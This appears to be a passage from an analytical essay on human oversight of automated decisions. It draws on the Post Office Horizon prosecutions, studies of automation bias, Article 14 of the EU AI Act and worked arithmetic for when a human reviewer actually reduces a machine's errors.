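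One of them was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. She told the court that Horizon was unreliable, but a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution, and in 2010 a jury found her guilty of stealing about £74,000. The judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case in England and Wales to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed this rule on the advice of the Law Commission, courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. If a defendant produced such evidence, the prosecution had to prove that the computer was reliable.

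The presumption about computers was unbalanced in practice, because a branch manager had no access to Fujitsu's error logs. The Post Office had access but failed to disclose evidence of faults. In 2019 the High Court found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 had not been "remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and held that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the government asked for evidence on whether to change it.

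Section 69, the old rule on computer evidence, might not have saved the defendants. The House of Lords had held in 1993 that a store detective familiar with a shop's tills could vouch for its computer, so a Post Office witness might well have satisfied the rule. Part of the fault was that the Post Office withheld evidence, which no rule about computers would have remedied.

The convictions also do not measure how far automation bias affects judges and juries, because many defendants pleaded guilty, often to avoid a more serious charge. In contested trials, people vouched for the computer system, so jurors who believed a Fujitsu engineer were deferring to an expert as much as to a computer.

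The cases show how deference to a machine can make past human decisions unreliable as a benchmark. A fraud detector tested against court verdicts in 2012 would have been marked wrong for clearing Misra. Those verdicts rested on Horizon's figures, though they looked independent of Horizon because judges and juries had delivered them.

### When people ignore good advice

Automation bias is far from universal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. Davis Vanguard reports that New York judges set bail in 41% of the violent felony cases in which a risk assessment tool recommended release and the law allowed bail. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence appears to have declined over time. In one laboratory study, people who saw an algorithm's advice about reoffending changed their own prediction in only 7% of cases.

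Doctors also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% for those who used only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without access to it. Many of the doctors who had access evidently made little use of the good advice available to them, though GPT-4 is now an old model and some of them may not have known how to prompt it.

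The evidence suggests that people defer too much when they lack the experience to judge the advice, as the junior radiologists did, or when they can't inspect the system that produced it, as in the Horizon trials. They also defer when they could be blamed for disagreeing. They are more likely to resist advice when they have information of their own and are used to making the decision themselves, as judges are. Seeing a machine make mistakes also makes people less willing to follow it.

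The same person can accept a machine's wrong recommendations and override its correct ones. Suppose a machine gives an official 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 90 of them correct, and the official overrides 20. If those 20 include all ten wrong recommendations, the official corrects ten decisions and spoils ten, so 90 are still correct. If they include only two of the wrong ones, the official corrects two and spoils 18, which leaves 74 correct. The override rate is 20% in both cases, so an agency that recorded only that rate could not tell them apart.

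## What human weaknesses mean for the design of oversight

Many laws require that a person be able to check, correct or stop a machine's decisions. But agencies usually adopt a machine because it does better than their staff in some respect, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green notes that finding these mistakes is harder than their old job, since judging a prediction takes more skill than making one.

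Suppose an official working alone would get 10% of benefit claims wrong, while a machine gets 5% wrong. If the official reviews every claim and overrules the machine whenever their decisions differ, the final decisions are the official's, and 10% are wrong. The official can improve on the machine only by knowing when to accept its decision over their own.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many of those that assess job applicants and benefit claims. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

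- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

The article includes no test of whether the oversight works. An overseer could have all these powers and still miss most of the machine's errors. Awareness of automation bias may not help much. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Training in using AI also did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from GPT-4o's wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on the companies that supply AI and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a reviewer who knows about automation bias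 may still accept the machine's answer if the agency allows only five minutes for a long file.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two checkers each independently reject 60% of false matches, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% get through, compared with 40% for a single checker. The second checker helps much less if the same resemblance fools both.

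EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. But a false match can do great harm in police work, and Green reports that London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

None of this applies yet. The Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Models on the market by then get a grace period as long as their design doesn't change significantly.

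The same regulation softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### When a check reduces errors

Let e be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of the machine's correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. For yes-or-no decisions, the check reduces errors only if

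e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose e is 5%, c is 60% and w is 5%. In every 100 decisions, the reviewer corrects 3 and spoils 4.75, so the error rate rises from 5% to

5% − 3% + 4.75% = 6.75%

This reviewer catches most of the machine's errors and leaves 95% of its correct decisions alone, but still makes the decisions less accurate overall. The machine makes nineteen correct decisions for every wrong one, so the reviewer has many more chances to spoil a decision than to correct one.

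The condition gets harder to meet as machines improve. For a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, the limits are:

| Machine's error rate | Share of correct decisions the reviewer can spoil before errors rise |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% |

A reviewer who wrongly overturns 5% of correct decisions helps when the machine's error rate is 10% but does harm once an update lowers that rate to 5%. An agency that tested its oversight only with the first version of the system would miss this change.

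The condition also means that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. In the example, only 3 of the 7.75 overrides are right, or 39%. An agency can check this version more easily because it has to examine only the overrides.

The answer can change if one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose officials review only the machine's refusals, so they can correct wrongful refusals but can also turn correct refusals into wrongful payments. With the same figures, they correct 3 in every 100 refusals and spoil 4.75, so the check is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful payment (4.75 / 3). Many people would say that it is. But if only 1% of refusals were wrong, the officials would correct 0.6 in every 100 and spoil 4.95, and a wrongful refusal would have to be more than eight times as bad to justify the check.

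An agency can also send reviewers only the cases where the machine is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and 30 of them fall among 100 cases identifiable in advance, such as those with missing documents. If the same reviewer checks only those 100, they correct 18 errors and wrongly change 3.5 of the 70 correct decisions. The total number of errors falls from 50 to 35.5. Identifying the cases is the hard part, because the machine's own confidence may be a poor guide, as it was for some of Jev's errors.

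People who want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy may accept some extra errors to get one. In the first example, that would mean 1.75 more wrong decisions in every 100.

### Green's two objections

Green first objects that people can't do what oversight policies ask. Of the 41 documents Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, but an agency can get around such a rule by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, which helps only if they use it well. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. They generally say reviewers should understand the system, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and others in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at spotting its mistakes.

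Some of Green's evidence about discretion is open to question. Judges in several American jurisdictions often detained people whom a risk tool recommended releasing, but they may have been stricter than the tool rather than worse at forecasting. Angelova and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing judges with the tool at equal release rates, and they find that most judges still did worse than the tool.

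Green's second objection is that the promise of human oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable and shifts the blame for them. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a court allowed judges to use the COMPAS risk tool in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of warnings about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score can only improve sentencing if it changes some sentences.

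The clearest case of shifted blame is in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Given 100 matches at that rate, even a superb reviewer who rejected 90% of the 96 false ones would pass about 10 false matches and at most 4 true ones. The check would easily meet the condition for reducing errors, but most of the people it left under suspicion would still be innocent, so the decision to buy the system mattered more than anything the detective did.

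Green therefore proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. In the first of two stages, the agency must justify the system in writing. It must rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is, and Green includes police facial recognition among these. For other uses, it considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous tests support the algorithm. If the tests support it, the algorithm can make decisions that need little discretion mostly or entirely on its own. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, people should decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it helps them.

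If the agency plans to combine people with the machine, it must also show that the combination works. Green suggests starting with experiments on lay people, which are quick and cheap, then running experiments with the officials who will use the system, and finally monitoring after launch.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report and decides whether to approve the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology. City departments must report on a technology's uses and effects, and the city council discusses the report at an open meeting before it votes.

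Under this proposal, elected officials would have seen the Detroit police chief's 96% figure before anyone was arrested. As Coglianese and Lai would notice, though, it requires an agency to justify a new algorithm but not its existing human process, however bad that process is. Green replies, correctly, that agencies can reform a process without adopting the algorithm, but the procedure doesn't require them to. Requiring the same report on the existing process would fix this. Councillors may also approve a bad system, and their vote could make it look even more legitimate than a human reviewer's involvement would.

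### The person on the spot

Institutions can test a system only in situations that someone has thought of. A reviewer may meet a claimant whose records the agency has mixed up with a stranger's, or a defendant who missed court because he was in hospital. Such cases may be too rare to show up in a trial of a few hundred files, yet disastrous for the people involved.

Green reports some support for this argument from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of an algorithm that estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. An evaluation found that staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. Green would keep such staff and objects only to relying on them as the main safeguard.

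Reviewers who can override an algorithm can also undermine the institution's goals. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, consider an employment service whose leaders choose an algorithm to further social goals, while local staff make the final decisions. Suppose the algorithm recommends 100 out of 1,000 job seekers for training, half of them women, and staff may change the decision for only 2% of the job seekers, or 20 people. If staff give ten women's places to ten men, the group selected for training becomes 40 women and 60 men. In a test on a standard dataset, Tschiatschek and colleagues also found that a reviewer limited to a few changes could have a large effect. They conclude that reviewers need a clearly defined role and information suited to it.

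One way to define the reviewer's role is to let reviewers correct the facts behind a score but not the weights given to them. A reviewer who learns that the defendant was in hospital could correct the record and run the score again. A reviewer who thinks the score gives too little weight to old convictions would report this to whoever is responsible for the formula. This would keep much of the benefit of local knowledge while leaving policy to the institution, though it would not suit decisions that call for mercy.

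### What the reviewer can find out

A reviewer who has only the machine's inputs and output can do little more than weigh them again, which people usually do worse than machines. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should ask what outside information a judgement needs, and whether the system's own record can supply it, before deciding who should check the system, how often, and who may change its goals.

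Li and colleagues give the example of an invented reference in a scientific paper, which can have authors, a title, a journal and a year, just like a real one. Someone who reads only the paper can't tell the two apart, and adding more readers doesn't help unless one of them looks the reference up. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that about one in 277 biomedical papers contained an invented reference in early 2026.

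Suppose a machine at a benefits office refuses a claim because a database lists a salary of £30,000. The file looks the same whether the salary belongs to the claimant or to someone else with the same name, so a second official could not tell which by studying it. A telephone call to the employer would settle the matter. Similarly, courts in the Horizon cases had the system's figures but not the error logs that might have cast doubt on them.

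The argument shows only that a check of the record can't always be right. Such a check may still be useful, since files can contain contradictions and an experienced official may know which databases are unreliable. A program can also supply the outside information, for example by searching a library catalogue. Li and colleagues accept automating routine checks once someone has validated them, but they hold that only people and institutions should have the authority to set and revise the system's goals.

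They also calculate how far apart checks can be when an AI agent carries out a long task. Suppose each step has a 95% chance of being right, and the designer wants at least a 50% chance that all the work since the last check is right. The checks can then be at most 13 steps apart, since 0.95¹³ is 0.51 and 0.95¹⁴ is 0.49. A task of 100 steps therefore needs eight checks. If each check repairs 99% of faulty work, the chance that any of them leaves a fault behind is at most 3.8%.

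This calculation assumes that checks never spoil correct work. If each check in the example also spoiled 5% of the correct work it examined, the chance of a fault would be about 22%. More frequent checks by a careless reviewer could therefore make the result worse.

### Measures for particular weaknesses

To reduce deference, an agency can have reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's. Green reports that this improved joint performance in experiments. This practice also gives the agency two separate opinions. If an official and a machine each get 10% of cases wrong independently, they will disagree on about 18% of cases, and a third person needs to review only those.

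Judging a case before seeing the machine's advice is more work for the official, who has to decide every case in full. People may also stick to their first answer, as they usually did in the laboratory study of advice about reoffending. Judging first is therefore best suited to serious decisions in which the reviewer has information the machine lacks.

Hiding names, photographs and other signs of identity is an obvious remedy for in-group bias, though the case for it is mostly indirect. For example, Indian judges were more lenient towards defendants who shared their rare surname, which required knowing the name. But an address or a school may reveal what the agency has hidden. Masking is also more practical for officials who review files than for judges, who can't avoid seeing defendants in court. The agency should still keep the hidden details elsewhere, because it needs them to check overrides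 for racial disparities, as Green recommends. An agency could test masking by hiding names from a random half of its reviewers.

Mackworth's dial-watching experiment suggests that people who only wait for alarms should have short shifts, because their attention declines. The results for Swedish nurses and readers of breast scans give less reason to limit how many cases a reviewer may decide in a row. Giving reviewers enough time for each file probably matters more.

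Rotation may also preserve skill. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while taking away the practice they need to handle them. Green cites this warning, as do Li and colleagues. Reviewers could spend part of each week deciding ordinary cases without the machine. This is a sensible precaution, but Bainbridge's argument doesn't show how much practice is enough.

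Seeded test cases are files with known answers that a manager mixes in with real ones. Some of the test files come with a wrong recommendation. Airport security does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Researchers did much the same when they deliberately gave radiologists and other doctors wrong advice, and found failures that ordinary supervision could easily have missed.

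Seeding a reviewer's caseload with known errors is especially useful when real errors are rare. If a machine errs in 1% of cases, a reviewer who checks 1,000 will see about ten errors. Catching six of them is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. With 100 seeded errors, catching 60 narrows the range to about 50–70%. The seeded files must also include correct recommendations, so that the agency can measure how often the reviewer wrongly rejects them. Reviewers may become more alert when errors are common, in which case the test will overstate how many they normally catch.

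An agency could use these records to decide who may override the machine. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, judges who overrode well did so about as often as judges who overrode badly, so a cap on overrides would restrict both. A better rule would give the final say to reviewers whose overrides are usually right and have the others refer doubtful cases to them. The study didn't test such a rule, which would face two problems in practice.

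One possible explanation for a reviewer's good record on overrides is luck. A reviewer who overrides at random, with an even chance of being right each time, has about a 10% chance of getting at least 30 out of 50 right. Among 60 such reviewers, about six would seem skilled. The agency should therefore check whether reviewers with good records also do well on later cases.

The other problem is selective labels. Only mistaken releases are discovered, so scoring overrides on observed mistakes alone would reward judges for detaining people. Seeded cases based on past defendants whose behaviour is known would avoid this.

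Some agencies make it harder for all staff to override automated recommendations. Allegheny County, for example, requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval. Green thinks researchers should evaluate this requirement. It might discourage careless overrides, but it could also discourage good ones, particularly if staff already fear being blamed for overriding the machine.

### Warning people about a machine's bias

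Instead of hiding a defendant's identity, an agency could warn reviewers that the machine may be biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) with 48 Americans without special expertise. Each participant read profiles of people supposedly up for parole, with a name, photograph, race, sex and criminal history, and decided whether to release them. The researchers adapted the profiles from real court data so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history or reoffending.

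Participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with a recommendation they believed came from an AI, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The order of these conditions varied. The recommendations and charts were simulated, and the recommendations were right only half the time.

| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
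| Accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Average gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 59% | 57% |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 76 | 73 | 65 |

The gap may have shrunk because the number of decisions doubled from one condition to the next, which is a simpler explanation than the charts having made people fairer, as Daish and colleagues conclude. They measured the size of each participant's gap and ignored its direction, so chance errors add to the average instead of cancelling out. Someone with no racial bias who is right 60% of the time and judges four Black and four white candidates will typically have a gap of about 27 points by chance. With 16 decisions the gap is about 19 points, and with 32 it is about 14. The gaps observed in the study follow almost the same pattern.

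The researchers say they found no significant problem with the unequal numbers in a simulation they ran beforehand, but that is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. They also found that the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% to 63%. But overall accuracy did not improve, and that share is unreliable for someone who refuses parole only two or three times.

The experiment therefore gives little reason to think the charts reduced bias. It suggests they made the system harder to use, and it found no significant change in how often people followed the AI. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of decisions in each condition would test the charts fairly. Adding a group who saw no names, photographs or race would show whether masking works better than a warning.

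### Testing people and machines together

An agency can't use the separate scores of a reviewer and a machine to predict how well they will do together. Suppose machine A gets 10% of claims wrong, all of them on handwritten forms. Reviewers soon learn to check those forms and correct 80% of the errors, which leaves 2% of claims wrong. Machine B gets 6% wrong, but its errors follow no pattern, so reviewers correct 20% of them, which leaves 4.8%. If reviewers wrongly change few correct decisions, the less accurate machine gives the better result. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Bansal and colleagues that found the most accurate AI was not always the best partner.

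Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. Their aim is wider than oversight. They argue that testing AI alone encourages developers to replace people, and that joint tests would encourage them to build tools that make people more capable. Kulveit and colleagues agree, and suggest measuring the pair's accuracy, how well people judge when to rely on the AI, and how well the pair recovers from mistakes.

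Evidence is mixed on whether a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study by Woelfle and colleagues in which people and AI together assessed systematic reviews with 89–96% accuracy, better than either alone, but the pairs set aside items on which they disagreed, which makes a high score easier to reach. Daish and colleagues, summing up other research, report that pairs still tend to do worse than the AI alone. This happened when doctors used GPT-4, and when most judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode their risk score. But in Dane County, a judge with the score demanded unnecessary cash bail less often than the score alone would have.

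A person and a machine working together are likely to beat the machine alone when the person has information that the machine lacks, or when the two make different mistakes and have a good way to settle disagreements. They are likely to do worse when the machine is much more accurate and the person overrides it on a hunch. Any test of the pair should therefore also measure the machine alone. Otherwise, a pair that beats the unaided person may look like a success even though the machine would have done better by itself.

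Kulveit and colleagues accept that joint tests are slow and expensive. They suggest testing the AI alone first, then with simulated users, and then with real people once the system is close to use. But they warn that simulated users probably show less bias and tiredness than real people and differ less from one another. Simulated users may be good enough for improving a screen layout, but they are a poor substitute in a test of oversight, because the agency needs to know how its own reviewers behave at the end of a shift, with a queue of files and a machine that is nearly always right.
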